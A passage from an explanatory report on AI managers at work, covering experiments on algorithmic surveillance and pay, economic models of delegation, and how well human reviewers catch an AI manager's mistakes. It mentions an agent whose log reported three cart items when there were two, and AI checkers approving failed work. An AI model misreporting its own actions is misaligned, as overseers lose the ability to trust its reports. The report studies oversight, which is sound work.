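The experiment also labelled managers as male, female or neither. Losers' ratings fell most steeply for AI managers with a female label. The finer differences between labels are uncertain, because each of the six versions of the manager had only about 31 winners and Cui and Yasseri analysed men and women separately. The evidence is much clearer that people judged a manager partly by whether they themselves had won. So an AI manager that approves every request, as Luna did, might be popular with its staff even if they would rather have a human in principle.

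Participants in these three experiments reacted to the idea of an AI manager, as no language model made any of the decisions. They may have pictured something quite different from the software an employer would install.

### Being watched by a machine

People may also react differently to monitoring when software does it. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) describes four experiments comparing reactions to being watched by software and by a person.

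In the first study, 107 people recalled times when they had been monitored by software and by a person. They remembered having less autonomy under the software and a stronger wish to resist it, for example by avoiding it or trying to trick it.

The next two experiments measured behaviour. Students on a video call worked in groups to invent themes for an amusement park while being watched by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was only an account with that name. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then spent five minutes alone listing attractions for the park.

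| | Watched by "AI" | Watched by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per student, first version (157 students) | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Ideas per student, second version (117 students) | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Criticised the monitoring, first version | 31% | 7% |
| Criticised the monitoring, second version | 12% | 0% |

One student complained that people were "just trying to think of ideas and the AI monitor went off". In the first version of the experiment, the assistant joined the call to deliver the message aloud, while the AI feed was present throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in the second version, and the students watched by "AI" still produced 20% fewer ideas than those watched by the assistant.

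It is unclear why the students produced fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek regard the drop as a form of resistance, but the students' sense of lost autonomy statistically accounted only for their complaints, not for their lower output. Stress is another possible cause, since one student said the AI had made the task more stressful and less creative. The students also earned nothing extra for more ideas, so workers on commission might complain just as much but keep up their output.

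In the last experiment, 814 people imagined selling by phone for a company that analysed a sample of their calls. Some read that the purpose of the analysis was to evaluate their performance, and others that it was to give them feedback to help them develop. Both measures below use a scale from 1 to 7.

| Purpose of monitoring | Who analysed the calls | Sense of autonomy | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
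| Evaluation | Algorithm | 2.49 | 5.20 |
| Evaluation | Human | 2.85 | 4.92 |
| Development | Algorithm | 3.18 | 4.34 |
| Development | Human | 3.03 | 4.55 |

When the purpose was evaluation, people felt less autonomy under the algorithm than under a human. They were also slightly more inclined to quit, though that difference could be due to chance. When the purpose was development, neither difference was significant, and both favoured the algorithm. Changing the purpose from evaluation to development lowered the intention to quit under the algorithm by 0.86 points, about three times the 0.28-point gap between algorithm and human under evaluation.

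These participants had no reason to doubt that the monitoring was for coaching, so their responses don't show that an employer only needs to describe its monitoring that way. If Dana's employer told her that it recorded her calls for training and then used one in a written warning, she would be unlikely to believe the next such promise.

An earlier paper, *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (Raveendhran and Fast, 2021), reports five experiments in which people were more willing to accept tracking by technology alone than tracking that involved humans, because they expected to be judged less and therefore to have more freedom.

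Schlund and Zitek explain the difference by arguing that tracking feels less controlling when its purpose is to inform the person being tracked. Someone whose smartwatch mistakes a bike ride for an idle hour can ignore the error, and it is a relief that no human sees the data. But if the watch also determines her insurance premium, the absence of a human becomes a problem, because she is stuck with the wrong result and nobody will listen to her explanation.

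Van Zoonen and von Bonsdorff (2025) found similar results among people who already work under such software. They surveyed European crowdworkers, who do paid tasks online, in three waves. Algorithmic surveillance was associated with less trust, a lower sense of fairness and more worry about privacy. These reactions influenced whether workers complied with the surveillance, altered it or resisted it. The pattern was stronger where the surveillance took workers' behaviour out of context.

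### Lower pay without protest

People may be at greater risk from an AI manager they don't think to question than from one they dislike. Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a workplace inside the video game Minecraft for *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*. In three ten-minute rounds, 382 players tried to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated each player as beginner, intermediate or advanced, which paid nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents respectively.

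Some players had a human manager, who was another skilled player, and others had one of two working AI systems. One system applied rules about how fast a player progressed towards the pickaxe, and the other had learned from people's ratings of recorded games. A fourth group had human managers who saw the rule-based system's recommendations.

| Manager | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
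|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29¢ |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26¢ |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18¢ |
| AI that learned from ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11¢ |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers. Yet players considered its ratings just as fair on average, and Dong and colleagues detected no loss of motivation. The AI that learned from ratings paid about 60% less, and both perceived fairness and motivation fell.

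Dong and colleagues think people take a disappointing rating less personally when it comes from a machine. Under human managers, players rated lower than they had rated themselves felt much less fairly treated than players rated higher. This difference was smaller under the rule-based AI, but not when a human delivered ratings that the same AI had influenced. The researchers warn of "silent exploitation", in which an employer avoids the anger that normally limits how badly it can treat people.

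The table suggests another reason for the lack of protest. The rule-based AI saved money by almost never giving the top rating, but it also gave the bottom rating half as often as the human managers did. Players may have resented missing the highest rate less than earning nothing. This wouldn't fully explain why disappointment mattered less under the rule-based AI, but it could help explain why average fairness didn't fall under that system but did under the other, which rated nearly half of all attempts as a beginner's.

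The result for motivation is also too imprecise to show that the rule-based AI left motivation unharmed. Its plausible effects include a drop as large as the one under the harsher system.

Most of the players were young men, the job lasted about 40 minutes, and they couldn't talk to one another or to their manager. Real workers compare wages, so Dana might accept a low rating from an AI only until she learned what the shop next door was paying. A language model could also improve or worsen people's reactions by explaining its ratings, which neither system in the game could do.

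### When people prefer a machine

People who have had unfair managers may see AI as an improvement. In a field experiment on performance evaluations that relied on structured data, employees considered AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023, *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence*).

This seems to contradict Lee, whose participants thought an algorithm's evaluation of a call-centre worker was much less fair than a manager's. But Lee's participants were judging a fictional manager, whom most assumed to be competent. Qin and colleagues studied employees at a real company, where the evaluations suited a machine because they depended on a lot of measurable information. The comparison was also with an average manager, so the best human managers might seem as fair as the AI, or fairer.

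Dong and colleagues cite several studies in which people valued the consistency of AI, particularly when they expected a human to be biased against them. One worker can therefore prefer an AI manager when her colleagues don't. Suppose that a store manager misjudges 10% of everyone's cases through carelessness and, because of a grudge, a further 20% of Dana's. Suppose also that an AI manager would misjudge 20% of everyone's cases because it misses facts that nobody wrote down. Dana would do better with the AI, which would be wrong about her 20% of the time instead of 30%. Her colleagues would do worse, because errors in their cases would rise from 10% to 20%.

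Whether people prefer a human or an AI manager depends on what they expect from each, and they can be wrong about both. Some participants in Lee's study trusted the algorithm because it followed rules, but one pointed out that someone could have programmed it to be biased.

### Working for an AI and a human together

One small study tested an AI manager and a human manager, separately and together, at Student Marketing Agency, which employs university students who work remotely with flexible hours. The AI manager, from the American company Inspira, helped staff plan their schedules, checked their timekeeping and sent reminders. According to the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, Inspira and academics from three American universities ran the study with the agency's senior manager, Hannu Rauma, and 26 of its 83 employees.

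| Who managed the group | Planned their workday in advance | Logged in on time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 44% | 42% |
| Human | 45% | 44% |
| Both | 72% | 46% |

The combination looks much better for planning but made almost no difference to punctuality. If the groups were of equal size, each had about nine people, so replacing one student who never planned with one who always did would raise a group's planning rate by about 11 percentage points. Two or three unusually organised students could account for the whole planning advantage.

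Published accounts of the study also disagree. Grensing-Pophal, in *Is There Management Potential for AI?*, reports that 74% of attempts to get staff to plan their day succeeded under AI, compared with 60% under a human manager. In the BBC's account, the AI only matched the human manager. Neither account explains the discrepancy, and Inspira sells the product, so the study is weak evidence for either claim.

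Rauma told the BBC that the AI had reduced his stress and improved his relationships with employees, because he no longer spent their conversations dealing with problems. His account is plausible and fits Li and Bitterly's advice to use AI for scheduling and people for support. But the AI reportedly did mostly planning and reminders, so it was closer to a coach than to a manager that can punish people. Staff might have found the arrangement less friendly if the reminders had led to disciplinary warnings.

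### Clones of a real manager

An employer could also try to keep the human relationship by having an AI imitate a particular manager. Executives including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Eric Yuan, the head of Zoom, have experimented with AI versions of themselves. But such clones were still hypothetical for most people when 13 managers and ten workers took part in the workshops described in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*.

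Participants hoped that a clone could stand in for an absent manager, pass on information, take over routine tasks and make the manager's guidance available to more people. Both managers and workers worried about who would be accountable for what a clone did and whether they themselves would still be needed. They expected less informal contact and more doubt about whether a message was really from the manager. Some thought efficiency gains could remove layers of management and weaken people's sense of belonging.

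Li and Bitterly's results make the worry about authenticity especially convincing. If people value a sympathetic message because they think somebody cares, the message loses much of that value once they know a clone wrote it. When they can't tell which messages the clone wrote, they may start to doubt the manager's own messages too. An openly artificial manager like Luna can't cause that confusion.

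Participants wanted workers to have a say in how companies designed clones. They also wanted clear limits on what a clone could do and time for trust to develop. Each workshop included managers and workers, which let them respond to one another's ideas but may have made some workers more diplomatic about their bosses than they would have been in private.

### What people tell pollsters and what they do

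People show more interest in AI managers in polls than the experiments on trust might suggest. Careerminds UK, which helps people who have lost their jobs find new ones, commissioned a survey of 600 full-time British employees. According to Workplace Insight's *Third of people think AI would do a better job*, 37% thought an AI manager would make them more productive, 26% thought less productive, and 38% expected no difference. But when asked who should give them feedback on their performance, 74% chose their line manager and only 14% an AI system.

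Enthusiasm for AI management rose with seniority. Senior staff may have more experience with AI, or they may have pictured a system that would manage other people.

The Chartered Management Institute (CMI, 2026), a British professional body for managers, reports that 70% of staff turn to AI apps for workplace guidance instead of their own managers. It uses the figure to argue that employers should train managers better. People who ask a chatbot how to handle a difficult customer are only seeking advice, so the figure is weak evidence of whether they would accept an AI that could discipline them.

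People's behaviour fits the polls in some studies and contradicts them in others. Most job applicants who had a choice picked an AI interviewer, but the debt collectors in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* did worse when they believed that their feedback came from AI. Schlund and Zitek's students also did worse, whereas the Minecraft players kept working for less money. The applicants were choosing an interviewer for one short conversation, while the debt collectors feared that AI would take their jobs, and a general poll question about "an AI boss" can't separate those situations.

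The evidence on whether people would stay in such a job is weaker still. Schlund and Zitek asked people whether they intended to quit an imaginary job, and Cui and Yasseri asked whether people would work with a similar manager again after an experiment that lasted about 12 minutes. None of these experiments recorded who resigned. Resignations would also be hard to interpret, because someone with rent to pay and no other offer may stay with a manager she doesn't trust.

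## When does it pay a firm to let AI manage?

The obvious reason for a firm to let AI manage people is to spend less on managers, who are expensive and mostly don't make or sell anything themselves. Whether this would save money overall depends on what the firm gets from its managers.

### Why firms have managers

In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Ewens and Giroud (2025) sort economists' explanations of why firms have managers into three groups. Managers may solve problems that their staff can't, process information that would overwhelm a single boss, or get people to work harder by monitoring them and offering the prospect of promotion.

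Several recent models of AI in firms build on the problem-solving explanation, which Garicano (2000) set out in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. A firm does better if its workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the rest up to a specialist, because many difficult problems seldom come up and training everyone to solve them would be wasteful.

This also determines how many people one manager can support. Suppose the chain that employs Dana has a complaints office, where each complaint takes a worker four hours. Let z be the share of complaints that workers can settle alone, and h the time the manager spends on each question, as a fraction of those four hours. With n workers, n × (1 − z) questions reach the manager every four hours, and answering them takes up h × n × (1 − z) of her time. She is fully busy when this equals 1, so her span of control is:

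n = 1 / [h × (1 − z)]

If workers settle 80% of complaints themselves (z = 0.8) and each question takes the manager an hour (h = 0.25), she can support 20 workers, who bring her four questions every four hours. If an AI adviser halved the share of complaints that reached her (z = 0.9), she could support 40.

In a large firm, having each manager supervise more people can remove a whole layer of management. If each manager supervises 20 people, a firm with 1,600 workers needs 80 managers, four people to manage them and one at the top, or 85 managers in three layers. If each supervises 40, the firm needs 40 managers and one person at the top, or 41 in two layers.

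If the AI answers only the easy questions, the ones that still reach the manager will be harder. If those take her two hours each instead of one, the saving disappears and her span goes back to 20 workers.

### AI that advises and AI that acts alone

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) added AI to this model. People range from someone who can't solve any problem alone to someone who can solve them all. The less knowledgeable become workers, and the more knowledgeable become "solvers", who help workers when they get stuck. Every AI agent can solve the same share of problems. In one version of the model, AI can only give advice, while in the other it can also do the work itself, so firms can use it as a worker or a solver.

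The incomes below come from working through the equations for two of the paper's examples. One unit is the value of one solved problem, and helping a worker takes a solver half as long as the work itself (h = 0.5).

| Whose income | No AI | AI can only advise | AI can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable person, AI solves 42.5% of problems | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Most knowledgeable person, AI solves 42.5% | 1.58 | 1.56 | 2.00 |
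| Least knowledgeable person, AI solves 85% | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Most knowledgeable person, AI solves 85% | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

In the model, the people who know least do best when AI can only advise. Computing power is so plentiful that this advice is free, so someone who knows nothing can solve 85% of problems with the better AI and keep all the proceeds. Once AI can act alone, a firm that uses it as an adviser gives up what the AI could have earned by working on its own, and the person it advises bears that cost.

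People at the top do best when AI can act alone, because it gives them cheap workers to supervise. One person who can solve every problem can support about 13 AI agents that each get stuck on 15% of problems. AI that can only advise competes with the advice these people give. Total output is always higher when AI can act alone, so a government that restricted AI to advice would reduce both inequality and output.

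The effect on human managers depends on how capable the AI is. If it can act alone but only as well as an ordinary worker, it makes routine work cheaper, and the most able human workers become solvers. If it performs as well as a solver, the weakest human solvers move down to routine work, and the remaining solvers have larger teams.

Ide and Talamàs assume perfect competition, so in their model firms make no lasting profit from using AI. All the gains go to workers and to the owners of computing power. A firm that adopted AI early might profit for a while, but the model covers only what happens once everyone has adjusted.

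Other assumptions matter even more. In the model, there is more work than people and AI could ever do, so nobody loses their job. When Ide and Talamàs instead let computing power outstrip the available work, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI became unemployed. The most knowledgeable people also lose if AI can solve every problem. Allowing more than two layers, by contrast, left many of the main results intact.

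The model also puts all knowledge on a single scale, so an AI that can solve a hard problem can solve every easier one. Real agents are much less consistent. Luna, for example, could negotiate with suppliers but lost its own staff handbook. A solver in this model is also more like a sounding board than an AI manager, because it only answers questions and never has to set anyone's pay or find out who has stopped trying.

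### Control and initiative

People put less effort into finding things out when they expect someone else to decide. In their model of formal and real authority, Aghion and Tirole show how this limits what a boss gains from keeping control. The subordinate's investigation makes a difference only when the boss hasn't found an answer herself, so he investigates less when she investigates more. He keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E) × b, where E is the probability that she is informed and b is what his favourite project is worth to him.

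If a boss gives a subordinate the right to decide, he investigates more, but she can't stop him from choosing what suits him. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss should keep decisions she already knows a lot about, and delegate those that matter little to her and a lot to the subordinate.

An overloaded boss gets some of the same benefit while keeping the right to decide, because her staff know she will rarely interfere. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisation always gives its bosses too much to do. An AI manager is never too busy to look into a decision, so it could discourage initiative more than a human manager would.

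In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) replace the boss's investigation with an AI system that finds the firm's best option with probability E. The firm must choose whether the AI or the person has the final say. The paper warns that people working with a good system may "fall asleep at the wheel".

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, e is the person's chance of finding out what the options are worth, and α is the value to the firm of the person's favourite, as a share of the best option. The firm can then expect this share of the best option's value:

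- if the AI decides: E + (1 − E) × e × α
- if the person decides: e × α + (1 − e) × E

The person's effort, e, depends on who decides. In one of the paper's examples, e is 1 − E if the AI decides and 1 − βE if the person does, where β is how much the person values the firm's best option compared with their own favourite. The table uses α = 0.8 and β = 0.4.

| AI's chance of finding the best option (E) | Person's chance (e) if AI decides | Person's chance (e) if person decides | Value to firm if AI decides | Value to firm if person decides |
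|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 100% | – | 80% |
| 25% | 75% | 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% | 74% |
| 75% | 25% | 70% | 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 10% | 64% | 91% | 84% |

With these numbers, an AI that finds the best option half the time leaves the firm worse off than having no AI, whoever decides. Letting the AI decide becomes better than letting the person decide once E passes 70%, but it beats having no AI only above 75%. A firm that can't get a system that good might deliberately choose a weaker one to keep its staff alert. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the person dislikes so much that they work harder to avoid having to use them.

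The example exaggerates the danger, because it assumes a person without AI always finds an answer, which no real manager does. It also overstates the AI's reliability by assuming that the AI always picks what the firm wants once it has found that option. Luna, by contrast, approved every request for time off, including some that closed the business. Athey and colleagues allow for biased systems in another version of the model, but they offer no data on how much effort people withdraw. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' customer-support study, the best agents followed the AI's recommendations more over time, which is consistent with the warning.

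In a shop, the effort that managers may stop making is mostly talking to staff. A store manager who expects an AI agent to write the rota has little reason to ask staff about their summer plans. When the agent then can't finish the rota because three people want the same week off, she no longer knows enough to resolve the clash.

### Are firms cutting managers?

Announcements suggest that some firms are cutting layers of management. Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was increasing the ratio of other staff to managers to remove layers. It also cited a plan by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, to cut 500 of the company's 4,100 roles, but that figure covers all roles, not just managers. In June 2026, a consultant told Fortune (2026) that chief executives now learn things as fast as anyone on the team and don't need a "translator". None of this shows that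 AI was the reason for a cut, and executives have an interest in presenting ordinary cost-cutting as innovation.

Ewens and Giroud offer better evidence, from more than 3,100 listed American firms. They inferred each firm's layers from job moves in millions of online résumés. If people often move from job A to job B but rarely back, B probably ranks higher, while frequent moves in both directions suggest the jobs are in the same layer. The average firm had ten layers, and firms had fewer after adopting AI. But the data cover 2016 to 2023, before today's AI agents and most workplace use of language models.

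Having fewer layers of management isn't necessarily good for a firm. Firms with more layers were more profitable and had less volatile share prices, although they also had higher overheads and less revenue per employee. In another version of the paper, Ewens and Giroud report that flatter firms coped better with COVID-19. These are correlations, and firms may have more managers because they are profitable enough to afford them.

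*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American start-ups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Managers' share of the workforce was about 15% lower in the AI start-ups (for example, 17% instead of 20%). Their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly. But they were also 25% smaller, and small firms need fewer managers anyway.

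Earlier software had a similar effect, though it didn't manage anyone. *Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* found that firms that adopted tools for organising shared work later hired fewer managers for each non-manager, probably because staff needed less supervision rather than because each manager could supervise more people.

Other evidence points towards narrower spans. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses data on 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier version of that paper found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% to 10% within six quarters, mostly by hiring less, while senior employment hardly changed. At that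 rate, a manager with 20 junior staff would end up with about 18. Senior employees aren't all managers, so the effect on spans is uncertain, but a firm can clearly use more AI without having fewer managers per worker.

Xu and colleagues' model could explain both patterns. Language models make confident mistakes that only someone with the right knowledge will notice. When AI first takes over routine tasks, the firm needs fewer workers but almost as many experts, so spans shrink. As AI improves, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, who refer fewer problems upwards, and spans widen. Xu and colleagues therefore warn firms against removing layers early, when they may most need experienced people to handle exceptions.

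Even very good AI might not widen spans indefinitely. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) divides the time a manager spends on each worker into routine coordination, which AI can reduce towards zero, and consequential decisions that still need a person. If those decisions take a fraction f of the manager's total time for each worker, the span cannot exceed 1/f. Suppose each worker takes 5% of a manager's time, which gives a span of 20, and 2% goes on those decisions. AI could then raise the span to 50 at most. Farach assumed, but did not measure, a minimum amount of time that a manager must spend on each worker. An employer willing to let AI make the consequential decisions too could reduce that minimum.

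None of the studies of real firms shows AI agents taking over managers' decisions. A firm can remove a layer of managers and leave the rest with more people to supervise. Fortune (2026) reported in April that three-quarters of human resources leaders surveyed by the research company Gartner said managers were already overwhelmed by their growing responsibilities. Introducing AI can add to that load. The American Association for Physician Leadership's *AI Adoption Is Overloading Your Middle Managers*, based on 18 interviews at two consulting firms, found that the strain fell mainly on middle managers.

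Managers may also slow the change. In an experiment with 2,000 American and British managers, *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* found that watching a video about AI displacing workers made them less willing to adopt AI, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. So the fact that a firm still has a layer of managers is weak evidence that AI couldn't do their work.

### The case for keeping human managers

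Distrust of AI could cost an employer money. Aghion and Tirole observe that employees give up control more willingly to managers they trust, and that a firm can pay people less if it lets them make the decisions they care about most. By the same logic, a chain that let an AI manager set everyone's hours might have to raise wages to keep its staff. However, the Minecraft players in Dong and colleagues' study accepted lower pay from an AI without losing trust in its fairness, so an AI manager could either raise or lower the wage bill.

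Managers also train their successors. Fortune warned in April that when each manager has more people to manage, those early in their careers get less coaching and mentoring. Ide and Talamàs cite a study of investment banks in which junior analysts became more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks the juniors had once worked on. An AI coach could replace some of the instruction, but it wouldn't replace the promotions. Ewens and Giroud found that firms with more layers promote more people from within and keep their staff longer. If Dana can never become a store manager because an AI agent has the job, she has less reason to learn how the shop works.

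A firm that replaces managers with AI sees the saving on salaries in its next accounts, but the losses from fewer promotions and less mentoring take years to appear. It could therefore remove too many managers even if it measured its costs carefully.

Human managers also have unwritten knowledge, which Ide and Talamàs assume AI can learn from examples. This is plausible for skills that many people share, such as calming an angry customer, because AI can learn from plenty of recorded examples. It is much less plausible for unrecorded facts about one workplace, and not knowing these facts also limits how well AI chooses between ideas.

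The cost of mistakes may be the most important consideration, and it varies widely between decisions. Suppose an AI manager saves a firm £40,000 a year and makes 2,000 decisions about staff in that time, with an error rate two percentage points higher than a human manager's. It makes 40 extra mistakes, so the firm gains only if they cost less than £1,000 each on average. A badly planned shift might cost £50 in overtime, but an unjustified dismissal could cost thousands in legal fees and recruitment. Even if the AI were equally accurate at both tasks, the firm could profit from letting it plan shifts but lose money by letting it dismiss people.

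An employer can have people check the AI's decisions, but checking takes up the time the AI was supposed to save. In the complaints office, AI advice raised the manager's span from 20 workers to 40. If she had to spend six minutes checking the AI's advice on each complaint, her span would fall back to 20. With 20 workers, she would spend two of every four hours answering questions and the other two checking advice.

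## Can people effectively check an AI manager?

People assigned to check an AI manager's decisions often miss mistakes, especially when they have many decisions to check and little time.

### Four chances to stop a bad decision

People can limit what an AI manager may do, approve its decisions before they take effect, audit them afterwards, or hear appeals from workers. Here is how each check might work in Dana's shop.

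| Check | Example | Information people need | Power people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | The agent cannot send dismissal letters | Which decisions could do serious harm | Control over the agent's tools and permissions |
| Approval before action | A manager reads each warning before it goes out | The clock-in record, Dana's explanation and the alternatives | The right to refuse, and time to use it |
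| Audit afterwards | An auditor re-examines 20 decisions a week | Complete records that the agent cannot edit | Authority to reverse decisions and suspend the agent |
| Appeal by the worker | Dana disputes a warning | The reason for the warning and the data behind it | Access to a person who can overturn it |

Of these checks, only limits on what the agent can do work when nobody is paying attention. An agent with no access to the payroll can't cut anyone's pay, however good its reasons sound. But whoever sets the limits has to foresee the harm. A ban on dismissals wouldn't stop the agent from cutting Dana's hours until she resigned.

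Human approval can prevent harm that nobody foresaw, but only if the reviewer is free to say no. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) uses the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for arrangements in which workers still answer for outcomes after an AI system has taken over all or part of the decision. A store manager would be in this position if head office blamed her for every bad warning but questioned her whenever she refused to approve a warning.

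Audits are better at finding patterns of error than at protecting the individuals affected. If 5% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who examines 20 a week has a 36% chance of seeing no errors in a given week (0.95²⁰). After ten weeks she would expect to have found about ten, assuming she recognises them. That might be enough to notice a pattern, such as most of the errors involving people who take the same bus, but those people would already have lost shifts.

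Appeals are valuable because Dana knows things about her own case that no reviewer does. However, they reveal only the mistakes that workers notice and are willing to dispute. Someone whose lateness the agent wrongly excused won't complain, and the Minecraft players showed that people may calmly accept low ratings from a machine.

Whoever does the checking should also be independent. Andon Labs, by contrast, both prompted and reviewed Luna's recommendation to dismiss an employee.

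### How many mistakes get through

Suppose an AI manager makes 200 decisions a week and gets 5% of them, or ten, wrong. A reviewer who checks all 200 and catches 40% of the errors will find four and miss six. The firm could truthfully say that a human had reviewed every decision, even though most of the errors got through.

Checking 200 decisions also takes a long time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people took just under four minutes on average to check one piece of an agent's work. At that speed, 200 checks would take about 13 hours. If the reviewer has only four hours, she can check about 62 decisions.

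| Decisions a week | Time for review | Decisions checked | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13 hours | 200 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 200 | 4 hours | 62 | 10 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 400 | 26 hours | 400 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 400 | 4 hours | 62 | 20 | 1.2 | 18.8 |

She could instead rush through all 200 decisions in her four hours, at 72 seconds each. That would be better than checking 62 properly only if she still caught more than about one error in eight.

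A better option is to choose which decisions to check. If ten of the 200 are warnings or dismissals, she could spend 24 minutes on each and let the agent assign workers to the till and the stockroom without her review. More small errors would get through, but those are easy to correct.

Reviewers can also add mistakes. If this reviewer wrongly overturned 3% of the 190 correct decisions, she would add nearly six errors while removing four. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

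Workers already seem to be skimping on checks. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, describes a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, which sells AI software to employers. The workers reported spending 6.4 hours a week making AI output usable, which includes checking it. Of those who used AI, 69% admitted passing on work they couldn't explain or even believed was wrong.

### Do better tools help?

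If reviewers miss errors because an agent's records are long and tedious, a clearer display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent uses a web browser for a person and shows its steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the existing display. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart contained two. A manager who approves warnings based on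 an agent's summary could make the same mistake, so she needs to see the original clock-in record.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Several people accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to those steps. But each design came with different questions, so the gap may be partly due to differences in difficulty.

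For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into a new display and compared it with the original. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Judging by the published averages, they caught the same number of wrong answers with each display, 13 out of 24. Their score was higher with the new display because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

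The new display did help people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. It also made participants who accepted a wrong answer more confident, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old display. An employer that bought such a tool might conclude from its managers' confidence that they were catching more mistakes.

These conditions were easy in some ways. Participants knew they were there to look for errors, and they could look up the answers themselves, whereas nobody can look up whether Dana deserves a warning. But a store manager knows her staff, and might see at once that the warning was wrong for reasons no display would show.

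Employers could also have a second AI system check the first, but that isn't obviously better. In CoworkerBench, a test of simulated workdays, four out of five models approved more than half of the days that an agent had failed.

### Why a sensible reviewer might stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows that a perfectly rational person could behave the same way, so the cause need not be inattention, which training might correct.

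In their model, a worker can do a task herself, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. She weighs her chance of success against the effort each option takes. Her employer cares about success too, but has more to lose from a failure than she does.

A simplified version with one fixed kind of check captures the main idea. The check is worth the reviewer's time when:

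chance of an error × chance of catching it × time that catching it saves her > time the check takes

Suppose each error she catches saves her 200 minutes of complaints and corrections. With a 5% error rate and a 40% chance of catching an error, a check saves her four minutes on average (0.05 × 0.4 × 200). If a check takes three minutes and 50 seconds, she will check every decision.

Now suppose the vendor improves the AI, and its error rate falls to 4%. A check now saves her only 3.2 minutes, so she stops checking. All eight of the AI's weekly errors then get through, compared with six before the improvement. Even without the improvement, she would have stopped if each check had taken 20 seconds longer, or if her chance of catching an error had slipped from 40% to 38%.

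The employer would have wanted her to continue, because an unjust warning might harm the shop far more than losing 200 minutes. But she made a reasonable decision about her own time.

In the full model, people can vary how thoroughly they check, so checking may decline gradually. The abrupt change comes when a worker stops doing the task herself. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to her than failure, so she loses an average of 1.4 units (10% of 14) when she hands over a task without checking. If doing the task takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, she does it herself. If it takes slightly more and she is bad at checking, she hands it over unchecked, and the success rate drops at once from 75% to 65%. Her employer has 26 units at stake on each task, so it loses an average of 2.6 units per task.

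If this is why people stop checking, telling them to be vigilant won't achieve much. Huang and colleagues find that more people would check if they were rewarded for checks their employer can observe, while tight time limits push people towards handing over work unchecked. But an employer may be able to observe only that someone opened a file and clicked "approve". Paying reviewers for the real errors they find would be harder to game, though it might tempt them to dispute good decisions.

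There is little evidence for the model. Huang and colleagues illustrate how an institution could apply it with data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases, but they don't present this as a test. The clinician got 17 completely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician using the AI got 15. They estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but that estimate depends on a single extra correct case. The model is useful because it identifies a cause of poor checking that employers can change, but nobody has shown how often that cause leads to poor checking in real workplaces.

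### What happens when an AI is on the organisation chart

The way an employer describes an AI system can also affect how carefully people check its work. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in human resources and finance 20 minutes to review the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an AI employee called ALEX-3, or a human employee called Alex, who reported to them.

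In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that the researchers recruited 1,261 managers and got 813 usable responses. Across the whole group, the label made no significant difference to how well people reviewed the documents.

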